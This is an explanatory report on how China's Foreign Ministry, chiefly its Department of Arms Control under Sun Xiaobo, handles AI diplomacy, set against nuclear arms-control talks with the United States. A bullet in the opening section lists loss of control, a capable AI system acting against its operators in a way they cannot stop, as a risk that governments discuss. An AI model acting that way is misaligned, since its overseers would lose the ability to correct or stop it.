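# AI in China's arms-control and foreign-policy bureaucracy, and what it means for US-China talks

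## Which institutions and ideas does a reader need to know first?

China's Foreign Ministry handles artificial intelligence (AI) in its Department of Arms Control, which also deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Chinese and American officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal talks on the dangers of AI. After President Xi Jinping met President Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026, the two sides agreed to set up an AI dialogue and hold its next round in November, according to UDN's *大陸外長王毅：中美有責任共同發展、管控AI* (2026), a report from Taiwan.

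In China's foreign ministry, arms-control diplomats are responsible for AI, and the director-general of their department, Sun Xiaobo, is also Coordinator for AI Affairs. But other officials have led the known official talks on AI with Washington. The ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led them in 2024, and a vice premier in charge of trade did so in September 2026.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists both of Sun's titles on the department's web page. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) points out that a White House security official and a State Department technology envoy ran the American side in Geneva, so arms controllers did not run that side either.

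### The Party above the ministry

The Communist Party has authority over the state in Chinese foreign policy. The Central Foreign Affairs Commission, a Party body chaired by Xi Jinping, sets the policy. Its office coordinates daily work, and the Foreign Ministry ranks below both.

The Law on Foreign Relations of June 2023 put this order into statute. Article 9 gives policy making, deliberation and coordination to a "central leading body for foreign affairs" (*The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, English text in China Daily, 2023). Later articles divide up the execution of policy. In China Briefing's (2023) translation, the State Council (China's cabinet) manages foreign affairs and concludes treaties, the Central Military Commission conducts exchanges with foreign armed forces, and the Foreign Ministry handles diplomatic affairs. So a Chinese diplomat who discusses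 AI in weapons is discussing matters that belong to the Central Military Commission, which has its own channel to the Party leadership.

*Emergence of the Central Office of Foreign Affairs* (Wu, 2021) traces the office back to 1981, when it was a small advisory staff under the State Council and ranked below the Foreign Ministry. Jiang Zemin moved it from the state to the Party in 1998. In 2007, under Hu Jintao, its director became a state councillor, a cabinet post above minister, and outranked the foreign minister for the first time. In 2018, Xi turned a less formal "leading small group" into the present commission.

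When Wu was writing, two different men held the two jobs, so he could say that the foreign minister was not China's chief diplomat. That changed in July 2023, when Wang Yi became foreign minister again while keeping the office directorship. He had left the ministry seven months earlier for the directorship, which Catterall (2023) described as the more senior position. His official profile, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi*, lists both posts and a seat on the Politburo, one of the Party's highest bodies. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that on 23 October 2026 Wang told two American visitors that AI must remain under human control and that China and the United States should discuss globally applicable rules for it. His statement carries more weight than it would from a foreign minister with no Party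 office.

Wang's double position does not raise the rank of the people who work for him. Vice ministers rank directly below him, and each is responsible for a set of regions and subjects. A profile of the ministry by the US-China Business Council (2020) shows one of them in charge of daily business, the General Office and Eurasian affairs. Assistant ministers rank one step lower and do similar work. A director-general, such as Sun, runs a single department. An AI proposal from Sun's department would normally go through an assistant or vice minister before it reached Wang, and would go on to the commission if it raised a question of policy.

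A vice premier is one of the top leaders of the State Council and ranks above ministers in the state hierarchy. Governments usually match ranks when they negotiate, so once talks reach the vice-premier level, a director-general can join the delegation but is unlikely to lead it.

### The vocabulary of arms control and AI risk

Arms control means agreed limits on how many weapons a state may have, of what kind, where it may place them, and how it may use them. Disarmament means reducing the number of weapons or eliminating them. Non-proliferation aims to keep weapons, and the materials and knowledge needed to make them, away from states and groups that do not have them. Export controls, under which a government licenses or forbids the sale of sensitive goods abroad, are one of its main tools.

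A single treaty can cover several of these aims. At the 2026 review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, Chinese diplomats gave separate statements to three committees, which covered disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

A confidence-building measure is a step, short of a treaty, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test. Such measures are easier to agree on because they leave each side's weapons as they are. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials.

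Diplomats sort talks into tracks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts, with the officials often attending in a private capacity. Track 2 talks include only outside experts, who can propose ideas freely because they cannot commit anyone to anything.

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, so the set changes with each major release. Private companies build most of them, and knowledge of how to test them is largely confined to those companies and a few specialist institutes. This leaves both countries with what the Asia Society briefing calls an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who can test the models are not the people with power.

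The AI risks that governments discuss fall under four headings:

- Misuse for weapons: a person or group could use a model's help to make or acquire a CBRN weapon.
- Cyberattack: attackers could use AI to find and exploit flaws in the software behind power grids, banks or hospitals.
- Military accident: an AI system in a weapon or a warning network could make an error that commanders mistake for an attack.
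- Loss of control: a very capable system could act against its operators' intentions in a way that they cannot stop.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework covers loss of control of AI, cyber misuse, and misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026, the Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

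CBRN misuse and military accidents are close to the problems arms-control diplomats already work on. Loss of control is much further from their usual work, because the danger comes from the AI system itself, even if no state or terrorist intends harm.

### Why the place of an issue in a bureaucracy might matter

People tend to explain foreign policy by assuming that a country had an aim and chose the action that served it. On this reading, Beijing assigned AI to its arms-control officials because Chinese leaders see AI as a strategic danger, and foreign governments can take the choice as a sign of that view. The Asia Society briefing reasons this way when it calls each government's choice of where to house the new dialogue a "signal of how it conceptualizes the problem".

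The political scientist Graham Allison named this habit of thought the rational policy model and proposed two alternatives. His case study was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1969) argued that what analysts see depends heavily on the "conceptual lenses" they look through. His longer conference paper of the same title (1968) develops all three models in detail.

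In Allison's **organisational process** model, a government is a loose alliance of large organisations. Each handles its own set of problems with its own routines and a limited stock of rehearsed actions, which Allison calls a repertoire. Leaders choose among actions that organisations already know how to carry out. They can disrupt an organisation's behaviour, but they cannot control it closely for long. The best forecast is therefore that an organisation will keep doing what it is doing now.

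During the crisis, for example, President Kennedy's advisers wanted to know whether aircraft could destroy the missiles in a narrow, "surgical" strike. Air Force planners had classed the missiles as mobile, so they did not examine that option and instead proposed a bombing campaign of up to five hundred sorties. In the second week, civilian experts looked again and found that moving the missiles took six days. The narrow strike became an option again, but the Air Force's classification had kept it from Kennedy during the week he decided on the blockade.

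Allison applied the same reasoning to arms talks with a communist state. The Soviet missile-defence programme seemed to him the product of one military organisation, the air-defence force, continuing its own work. He wrote that Soviet-American negotiations could limit such defences only if Soviet leaders interfered with that organisation.

The **bureaucratic politics** model shifts the focus from organisations to their leaders, who bargain with one another. Leaders' jobs shape what they see and want, hence the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". In a dispute over the B-36 bomber in the late 1940s, an American admiral called the aircraft a bad gamble with national security and the civilian head of the Air Force praised it, as people expected of each. Established channels also matter a good deal because they determine who takes part in a given kind of decision, when they do so,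 and whose staff carries it out.

Allison presented these as tendencies. He thought a person's job allows reliable prediction "in many cases", though character and old loyalties can make it less reliable. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, accepts that the work has been influential but argues that even the revised 1999 edition fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unsolved. The models are probably best used to suggest questions that the evidence can then answer.

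China specialists developed a related account, **fragmented authoritarianism**, from their own material. The usual reference is Lieberthal and Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988), and Lieberthal restated the argument in the opening chapter of Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992). In this account, authority below the very top of the Chinese system is divided. Every body has a rank and a field of work, and a ministry cannot give orders to another ministry of the same rank. A project that touches several fields therefore moves only when all the bodies involved agree, so each has something close to a veto and they have to bargain.

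Lieberthal found that hardly anyone questioned the right of the top leaders to decide whatever they liked, which is why the term includes the word "authoritarianism". Problems arose lower down, when decisions were vague. Melanie Manion, a contributor to the volume, found that officials in the middle of the personnel system treated a flexible policy much as if it were no policy at all.

This may not fit diplomacy well. The evidence came overwhelmingly from economic agencies, because those were the ones that let foreign scholars in, and the six groups of bureaucracies Lieberthal concentrated on did not include foreign affairs. Bargaining also seemed to require something tangible to trade, and the Foreign Ministry has no chips, data centres or research budgets to offer. Nina Halpern's chapter may offer a closer parallel. She describes research institutes of the 1980s that could not give anyone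 orders and competed to convince the premier, which she calls "competitive persuasion".

Xi has also moved foreign-policy decisions to higher levels of government since those years, as Wu documents. But the Asia Society's 2026 briefing still describes China's AI governance as "fragmented by design", and finds that the Foreign Ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the bodies that manage AI at home.

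### What each account predicts for an issue given to arms controllers

None of these writers had AI in mind, so any forecast about it extends their reasoning.

If the organisational process model is right, arms-control diplomats should treat AI with the tools they already have, such as statements at the United Nations, working papers, proposed norms between states, limits on military use and perhaps notifications. They should have little to offer on how to test a frontier AI model. Of the ten documents listed on the department's web page from April to October 2026, six dealt with nuclear matters and two with AI, which gives some idea of its usual work. The prediction would be wrong if the department's AI work proved very different from its work on weapons, for instance if most of it concerned training and infrastructure for developing countries. The model also gives a reason to doubt that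 placing AI in this department was meant as a message, since an office may be given an issue simply because it already does something similar.

The theory of bureaucratic politics predicts that Sun's department will push to treat AI as a security issue and to take part in the talks. It also predicts that whoever controls the channel in which the talks arose will lead them. The new dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, so the theory would have trade officials lead it. They did in September 2026, but this is weak evidence because the prediction was made after the event. A better test would be to see who leads if the dialogue separates from trade.

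If authority in Beijing is as fragmented as Lieberthal and Oksenberg's account suggests, arms-control diplomats can easily state principles but cannot promise specifics, such as sharing test results or reporting an incident in a military system, until other bodies consent or the top leaders order it. A clear instruction from Xi would then matter far more than which department handles the talks. Evidence that the diplomats' department had committed other agencies on its own authority would weaken this account.

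Some of these forecasts are easier to check than others. Diplomatic statements are public, so anyone can compare the department's AI work with its nuclear work. Bargaining is much harder to trace. Allison warned that documents tend to obscure it and that the analyst needs to question the participants while their memories are fresh. In China, even in the relatively open 1980s, no foreign scholar had systematic access to serving ministers or anyone above them, as Lieberthal and Lampton record. Outsiders mostly have to infer Beijing's internal bargaining over AI from who attends the talks and what they are able to sign.

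## Which office of the Foreign Ministry handles AI, and why that one?

The Foreign Ministry's website gives the clearest public evidence that its Department of Arms Control handles AI. The department sorts its position papers into eight files, including one for AI, as the ministry's page *Artificial Intelligence Issues* shows. The other seven cover nuclear issues, chemical and biological weapons, non-proliferation, outer space and missiles, conventional arms, information security (the ministry's heading for cyber issues), and general security and arms control.

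China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also publishes a short account of the department's functions, and AI does not appear in it. The account covers arms control, disarmament, non-proliferation, export control and "global and regional security". In these fields the department develops policy, organises treaty negotiations, works with other departments on China's treaty compliance, and guides Chinese embassies. The wording was almost identical on an earlier ministry page, *The Department of Arms Control*, in April 2024, although the department's AI work grew a good deal between then and November 2026.

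The omission probably means little. The account also omits cyber issues, although the department has had an office for them since 2013. Officials seem not to have updated the text, and "global and regional security" is broad enough to cover both subjects.

The department also lists AI items alongside arms-control items in its recent work. In March 2026, *Activities*, another page of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed a spokesperson's remarks about American use of AI in cyberattacks on China a few lines above a workshop in Guangzhou on the Biological Weapons Convention. These lists show what the department collects, not always what its own staff wrote. The department has also filed a vice minister's speech on global AI governance, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025).

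### The director-general and the coordinators

Sun Xiaobo has headed the department since at least July 2023, and he probably became "Coordinator for AI Affairs" between May and October 2025. *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ministry's report on a May meeting he co-chaired with British officials, gives his title only as director-general. The earliest known use of the AI title dates from 20 October 2025, when Sun opened a training course in Shanghai for officials from more than 20 countries, as the ministry reported in *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025). There is no known announcement of the appointment, and the ministry may have left an existing title out of its May report.

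He appears to use his two titles for different audiences. Besides the Shanghai course, he spoke as Coordinator for AI Affairs at a press conference for the World AI Conference in July 2026 and at a meeting on AI and human development in Xi'an that August. He spoke about development each time. At the press conference, he said China was helping countries of the Global South strengthen their AI capacity so that they would benefit equally, according to the ministry release *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends Press* (2026). In Xi'an, the eastern end of the ancient Silk Road, he told the UN's deputy secretary-general and other guests that "tokens", the small units of text that language models process, had replaced the old courier stations. The ministry reported this in *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends* (2026).

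Sun spoke as director-general at the 2026 review conference of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that October. Three appearances as coordinator are too few to establish a rule, but a diplomat offering AI training to developing countries has an obvious reason not to introduce himself as the head of arms control.

The AI title follows an older one for cyber issues. Fu Cong was Coordinator for Cyber Affairs by June 2014, the date of a U.S. Embassy in Beijing report on a workshop, *China Uses UN Conference to Promote Its Vision of Cyberspace* (2014). Wang Lei had the post by October 2019, the date of *Speech by WANG Lei, Coordinator for Cyber Affairs* (2019). By November 2024, when he met the Swiss ambassador, the ministry had widened his title to Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs (*Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs of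 the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2024). He still had that title in May 2026.

The best description of the job comes from Geopolitechs, whose author is a former ministry diplomat. Wang manages the Cyber and Digital Affairs Office in the Department of Arms Control. He ranks between a division head and a deputy director-general, which is not very high, but he plays a large part in developing China's positions on cyberspace and represents China in multilateral negotiations. According to Geopolitechs, the ministry needs someone in this post who knows both the technology and diplomacy because it has little traditional expertise in cyberspace.

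A coordinator speaks for the ministry on a subject that cuts across its usual work, and does much to shape its position. The title carries no set rank. Wang is junior to a deputy director-general, whereas Sun runs the whole department and had authority over its staff before he took the AI title. No public evidence indicates that the title lets Sun give orders to other ministries, or even to other departments in his own ministry.

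The ministry does not say how many people work in the department or whether any division works only on AI. Wang's office may do much of the AI work. Geopolitechs, writing about a speech Wang gave in 2024, called the office very important in forming China's stance in AI dialogues. But Sun seems to have taken the AI title after that, and he may have moved the work elsewhere.

The department's deputies have changed quickly. In April 2024 they were Ma Shengkun and Li Chijiang, who had directed the cyber office ten years earlier. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed Li and Wang Daxue on a later version of the page, whose newest entries date from May 2025. By November 2026, Wang was the only deputy. The ministry does not specify on the page which deputy, if any, oversees AI.

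### Seven documents, one of them on military use

In July 2026 the department's English file on AI contained seven documents. The subjects in the right-hand column are based on the documents' titles and, for the Global AI Governance Initiative, on its text.

| Date | Document | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Position paper on strengthening ethical governance of AI | Ethics |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | General principles, with a passage on military use |
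| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance | General governance |
| September 2024 | AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All | Help for developing countries |
| April 2025 | Document for the UN on AI in the military domain | Military use |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | General governance |
| September 2025 | AI+ International Cooperation Initiative | Cooperation between countries on AI |

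Only the April 2025 document is mainly about military AI. China submitted it to the United Nations under General Assembly resolution 79/239, and it covers the opportunities and challenges that military AI poses for international peace and security.

This list slightly undercounts the military work. The department's AI file omits the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* of AI, which the ministry issued in 2021. With that paper included, two of the eight documents concern military use, while most still concern ethics, general governance and development.

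### How the file grew

Diplomats first dealt with AI mainly as a weapons issue. For about a decade, governments discussing military AI talked mostly about autonomous weapon systems, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention. Since 2023 governments have also discussed software that helps commanders with targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. Geneva was the centre of the talks on autonomous weapons until 2025, when they spread to New York, according to the following year's chapter of the same title (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026).

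China's 2021 paper dates from this period. The ethics paper came in November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its title no longer mentions the military. By the following summer, the department was discussing AI in its regular meetings. On 15 August 2023, Sun met the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, in Beijing, and they discussed AI along with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, outer space and cybersecurity. The ministry recorded this in *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2023).

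Two months later Xi Jinping put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Chinese diplomats have cited as their starting point ever since. Its Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), posted by the Shanghai Development and Reform Commission, begins by saying that AI brings huge opportunities and unpredictable risks. It says governments should give equal weight to development and security, exchange information, and work towards broadly supported frameworks and standards. It also welcomes the participation of companies, research institutes, civil groups and individuals.

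Under the initiative's more specific proposals, AI should serve human welfare and help with problems such as climate change and biodiversity loss. Anyone who supplies AI products to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws. The initiative opposes using a technological lead to manipulate public opinion, spread false information or interfere in another country's affairs. It calls for joint action against terrorists, extremists and criminal groups that misuse AI. It also urges countries, especially major powers, to be cautious and responsible when developing and using AI for military purposes.

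An arms-control office would have experience with the initiative's clauses on terrorism and military use, but the clauses on climate, public opinion and product sales are much further from its traditional work. The department still placed the whole initiative in its general list of documents. In April 2024 it appeared there near Chinese working papers on the nuclear submarine plans of the United States, Britain and Australia, and on waste water from the Fukushima power station.

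From 2024 the ministry's AI work grew mostly on the development side. The Action Plan of September 2024 promises capacity building for developing countries, meaning training, infrastructure and technical help. The Shanghai course that Sun opened in October 2025 was one of the steps in carrying out the plan. Another course, at Peking University in September 2026, drew participants from 37 countries, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson presented a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, as part of the same effort to make AI technology and services easier to obtain. China published a progress report on the plan in October 2026, and a ministry spokesperson invited more countries to join the organisation, according to People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries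 to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026).

The military side continued on a smaller scale. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, took part in UN discussions of military AI. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) summarizes him as saying that the spread of military AI is irreversible and that its responsible use is important for humanity's common security.

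This history only partly supports the forecast drawn from Allison's organisational process model. The department has used its usual methods of position papers, submissions to the UN and proposed principles for states. But most of the content has little to do with weapons, and training courses for foreign officials seem far from nuclear disarmament. They seem less strange given that the department's cyber work already included a similar offer.

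### Who else in the ministry works on AI

Several people outside the department also speak for the ministry on AI. Ma Zhaoxu, then a vice minister, addressed the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance in Shanghai in July 2025. Assistant Minister Liu Bin addressed the meeting a year later, according to EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), a reprint of a ministry release. Liu is more junior than Ma, but the change does not show a loss of interest, because Xi himself gave the opening speech in 2026.

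Liu now appears regularly at events on the development side. He opened the September 2026 course at Peking University, where he warned that AI could make rich countries richer. On 31 July he watched representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam sign the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The ministry has not made clear whether he supervises Sun's AI work or only represents the ministry at events where foreign ministers and ambassadors expect someone of higher rank.

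China's missions abroad also handle some of this work. Shen speaks on military AI as ambassador for disarmament, while Fu Cong, now China's ambassador to the United Nations in New York, works on AI capacity building. In May 2026, Fu and his Zambian counterpart chaired a meeting of the Group of Friends, an informal group of UN members, on capacity building. More than 120 people attended, including a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026).

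At headquarters, the North American department led the 2024 talks, and the Department of Treaty and Law may also have a role. The web address of the report on the Shanghai course suggests that the ministry filed it in the treaty department's section. This is thin evidence, since the placement could simply have been a webmaster's choice.

### Why arms control?

The ministry has given no known public reason for its choice. Four explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true.

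**One explanation is that Chinese leaders see AI as a security matter.** Foreign governments may find this explanation the most natural, and official language gives it some support. The 2023 initiative puts development and security on an equal footing. According to Liu, Xi asked governments in July 2026 to be more aware of risk and to make sure that AI is secure and controllable. Chinese scholars had also considered arms control as a model. In the Chinese journal article *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023) reviewed proposals to draw on arms-control experience, to ban lethal autonomous weapons outright, or to regulate how the technology itself develops. They concluded that no single proposal could prevail in the short term.

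The department's own documents make this explanation hard to accept as the main one. Officials who saw AI chiefly as a danger would be unlikely to fill the file with plans to spread it. Liu also listed security as just one of four perspectives in Xi's speech, alongside development, civilisation and governance. The ministry's papers of 2021 and 2022 came before ChatGPT made advanced AI a concern for heads of government, so if the department was already responsible for those papers, its role cannot have been a response to frontier models. However, the website does not show when officials created the AI file, and they could have added the 2022 paper to it after the paper was published.

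For the same reason, the Asia Society's view that such choices are signals applies better to a new dialogue than to this department. The department has gradually collected documents on AI since the early 2020s, so outsiders can learn much less from it about what Chinese leaders think now.

**The department took on AI through the talks on autonomous weapons.** When AI came up in Geneva as a question about weapons, the officials responsible for conventional arms control were the obvious people to answer. Once they had written the ministry's first papers on AI, colleagues would have had reason to send them the next request too. The ministry addressed military AI in a 2021 paper, ethics in 2022 and general governance in 2023, which fits this explanation. The explanation also fits how Allison expected large organisations to behave.

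Inheritance explains why the arms controllers first got the AI file better than it explains why the file later grew. The ministry could have left military AI with them and given development, standards and training to another department. It did something similar at the United Nations, where Shen speaks on military AI in one setting and Fu promotes capacity building in another, but at headquarters Sun handles both subjects.

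**The department knows how to negotiate at the United Nations.** It leads China's delegation to the General Assembly's disarmament committee and organises treaty negotiations, so its diplomats know the procedures and many of the people. That experience is relevant because Chinese officials repeatedly say the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance. Sun said so in Shanghai and Xi'an, and Ma told the UN's technology envoy the same in July 2025, as the ministry reported in *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with U.N. Under-Secretary-General* (2025).

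But other parts of the ministry also have UN experience, including the Department of International Organizations and Conferences, where Fu Cong began his career in 1987. If UN skills had been the only consideration, the ministry could just as well have chosen that department, particularly for training courses that implement a General Assembly resolution. UN experience probably made the arms controllers an acceptable choice, but it probably wasn't why the ministry chose them over others.

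**Cyber issues came first.** On 14 June 2013 the ministry announced an office for cyber diplomacy, which South China Morning Post's *Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs sets up cyberdiplomacy office* described as the first of its kind on the mainland. The ministry placed the office in the Department of Arms Control, according to Geopolitechs. The announcement came shortly after Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance of computer networks in Hong Kong and on the mainland. A ministry spokeswoman said governments should make rules for cyberspace under the UN and that China would discuss the subject with the United States in an existing working group, according to China Daily's *China's Foreign Ministry sets up cyber security office* (2013).

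The department therefore had about ten years of practice with a civilian digital technology that also has military uses before the Global AI Governance Initiative appeared. Li Chijiang set out the department's approach to cyberspace in *Walk hands in hands toward an information era* (2019), a few slides for the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for Asia and the Pacific. Li gave top priority to norms for how states behave, said that the United Nations should play the leading role, and asked governments to help developing countries build cybersecurity capacity. The AI documents repeat all three ideas. The training courses that seemed odd beside nuclear disarmament thus have a precedent in the department's earlier work on cyberspace.

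China's specific complaints about AI also resemble its earlier ones about cyberspace. At the Beijing workshop in June 2014, Fu said China guarded its sovereignty in cyberspace because "some countries" used the free flow of information to spread lies about other governments. Nine years later, the Global AI Governance Initiative opposed using AI to spread false information and interfere in other countries. Fu also said it was unacceptable to develop cyber weapons first and try to control them later, which is close to the usual argument for early limits on military AI. The ministry ran the workshop jointly with a UN centre for peace and disarmament, so cyber diplomacy was already taking place in an arms-control setting.

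Some of the people are the same as well. Fu was cyber coordinator before he became disarmament ambassador in Geneva in 2015, and he headed the Department of Arms Control from 2018 to 2022, when the ministry issued its first two AI papers. Li went from the cyber office to deputy director-general. With this experience, they could treat AI as another new technology that needed UN rules, and they could reuse the title of coordinator.

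Of the four explanations, the cyber precedent accounts for the most: the title, the breadth of the file and much of its language. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because no known document states that officials gave AI to the department because of its cyber work. The department also keeps separate files for information security and AI, under separate coordinators, so it does not treat AI as a branch of cyber policy. Nor does the precedent explain why cyber diplomacy went to the arms controllers. The likely reason is that governments were discussing cyber threats at the United Nations as a matter of international security long before the ministry had an office for them. In *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei*, delivered in Geneva in May 2026, Wang (2026) looked back on nearly 30 years of such talks.

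American officials had encountered this approach before anyone applied it to AI. At the 2014 workshop, Fu and his colleagues promoted an International Code of Conduct for Information Security, which China and other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation had proposed to the UN in 2011. Tom Dukes of the State Department told them the code was fundamentally at odds with freedom and human rights.

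## How is AI tied to nuclear, chemical and biological arms control?

The Department of Arms Control still works mainly on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and AI is part of that work to a different degree for each. The Chinese and American presidents agreed on one sentence about human control of nuclear weapons while their arms-control officials were not meeting. China has held an AI training course with the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Chinese diplomats have said very little in public about AI and biological weapons.

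The same few people speak for China in most of these settings. Sun Xiaobo led the delegation to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, in 2025 and 2026. Shen Jian, the ambassador for disarmament affairs, spoke in two of the three main committees at the 2026 nuclear review conference, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statements and Documents* page. He also speaks on chemical and biological weapons in the First Committee. A separate delegation speaks for China at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

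### China's nuclear doctrine

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and it wants the other nuclear powers to promise the same. In *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*, delivered at the review conference in April 2026, Sun (2026) called for a treaty on no first use, or at least a joint political statement. He also said China would keep its self-defence strategy and no-first-use policy, stay out of arms races, continue working to reduce strategic risks, and hold its arsenal at the minimum level that national security requires.

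The item on that list about strategic risks was worded differently in October 2025, when Sun told the First Committee in *中国代表团团长、外交部军控司司长孙晓波在第80届联大一委一般性辩论上的发言* that China's willingness to take part in dialogue on reducing those risks would not change. The English text of the April 2026 speech mentions efforts to reduce them but not dialogue. The omission could be due to loose drafting or translation, but it fits the rest of the April speech, which was cold towards talks.

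China also insists that the countries with the largest arsenals disarm first, meaning the United States and Russia. New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, expired in February 2026, and Sun urged Washington to consider Russia's proposal for what should follow. The United States had instead proposed a multilateral dialogue on nuclear arms control. Sun called this an attempt to shift America's responsibility onto others and said China had no interest in it.

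The other dispute is over disclosure. China does not publish the size of its arsenal. In May 2026 its delegation told the conference's committee on disarmament that nuclear states differ too much in forces and circumstances for a single standard of openness. It said openness measures should be voluntary and equal and should not compromise national security, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026). A country with a smaller force has a military reason to limit disclosure, because an attacker who knew the number and location of its weapons could hope to destroy them all at once.

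The United States sees the same secrecy as a threat. In November 2025 an American delegate told the First Committee that China's nuclear build-up was opaque and the largest since the end of the Cold War. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made transcript, records her government's view that China and Russia's refusal to engage in meaningful arms control was the obstacle to disarmament.

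China has voted in line with both positions. The committee's yearly Japan-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons called in 2025 for negotiations among the three countries with the most nuclear weapons, apparently including China, and urged all nuclear-armed states to be open about their policies and weapons. China voted against it, Adnkronos' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* reported. In October 2026, China also opposed the new version, along with Russia, Iran and North Korea, while 150 countries supported it and the United States abstained. By then the nuclear review conference had ended without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

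### The consultations of November 2023

On 6 November 2023, Sun met Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, at the State Department. It was their countries' first round of arms-control consultations in several years. Stewart described the meeting to Kimball and Giacomo (2024) the following April, in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*.

The American side had brought officials from several agencies, and the Chinese side had done so "to a certain degree". The Americans asked how China's build-up fitted its promise of no first use. They also asked about signs that China was preparing for "launch on warning", which means firing missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. China had said in 2019 that it did not need this ability and that having it would be inconsistent with no first use. Stewart said the Chinese could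 not answer many of the questions, though they had questions of their own.

One of the most modest US proposals was that each country notify the other before testing a missile, as China and Russia already do under their own agreement. China did not take it up and offered no proposals at the meeting. In February 2024, Sun proposed an agreement on no first use. Stewart said she would discuss it but had many questions about a promise that seemed inconsistent with what China was building.

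The two governments disagreed about what should come first. Stewart wanted to start with transparency, because it would build the trust that any binding agreement needs. Chinese officials wanted a promise about intentions, and treated detailed disclosure as each country's own decision. The same disagreement could easily return in talks on AI. Two governments can declare that humans must control AI without revealing anything, but exchanging test results or accident reports would give each side information about the other's systems.

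No second round followed. In May 2024, Asia Financial quoted a State Department spokesperson as saying that Beijing had "declined a follow-on meeting" and had not responded substantively to American suggestions, which included better communication in a crisis, steps to lower tensions in space, and notices of missile tests.

On 17 July 2024, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian announced that China had put off discussions of a new round of talks because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. He held Washington responsible for the break. This is a clear case of linkage, in which progress in one set of talks depends on another dispute.

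Taiwan may not have been the whole reason, because Beijing had been refusing a second meeting for at least two months before the announcement. American arms sales to Taiwan began much earlier, so they may also explain those refusals. But Beijing may also have disliked being questioned about its arsenal and used Taiwan as a convenient reason to stop the talks.

The Geneva meeting on AI took place in May 2024, the same month the State Department complained about the nuclear talks, so Beijing could keep the two subjects apart when it wanted to. The ministry's North American department led the Geneva delegation, which may have made this easier, though there is no evidence that it led for this reason.

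China later did part of what Stewart had asked for. In his April 2026 speech, Sun said China had recently notified "relevant countries" before ballistic missile tests. He presented this as voluntary, and it does not oblige China to give notice next time. Even so, it suggests that Chinese officials may accept a practice they would not put into an agreement.

### What Biden and Xi agreed

American arms-control officials had also been asking China and Russia to promise that humans, rather than AI, would control their nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department said the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control and would welcome similar statements from both countries.

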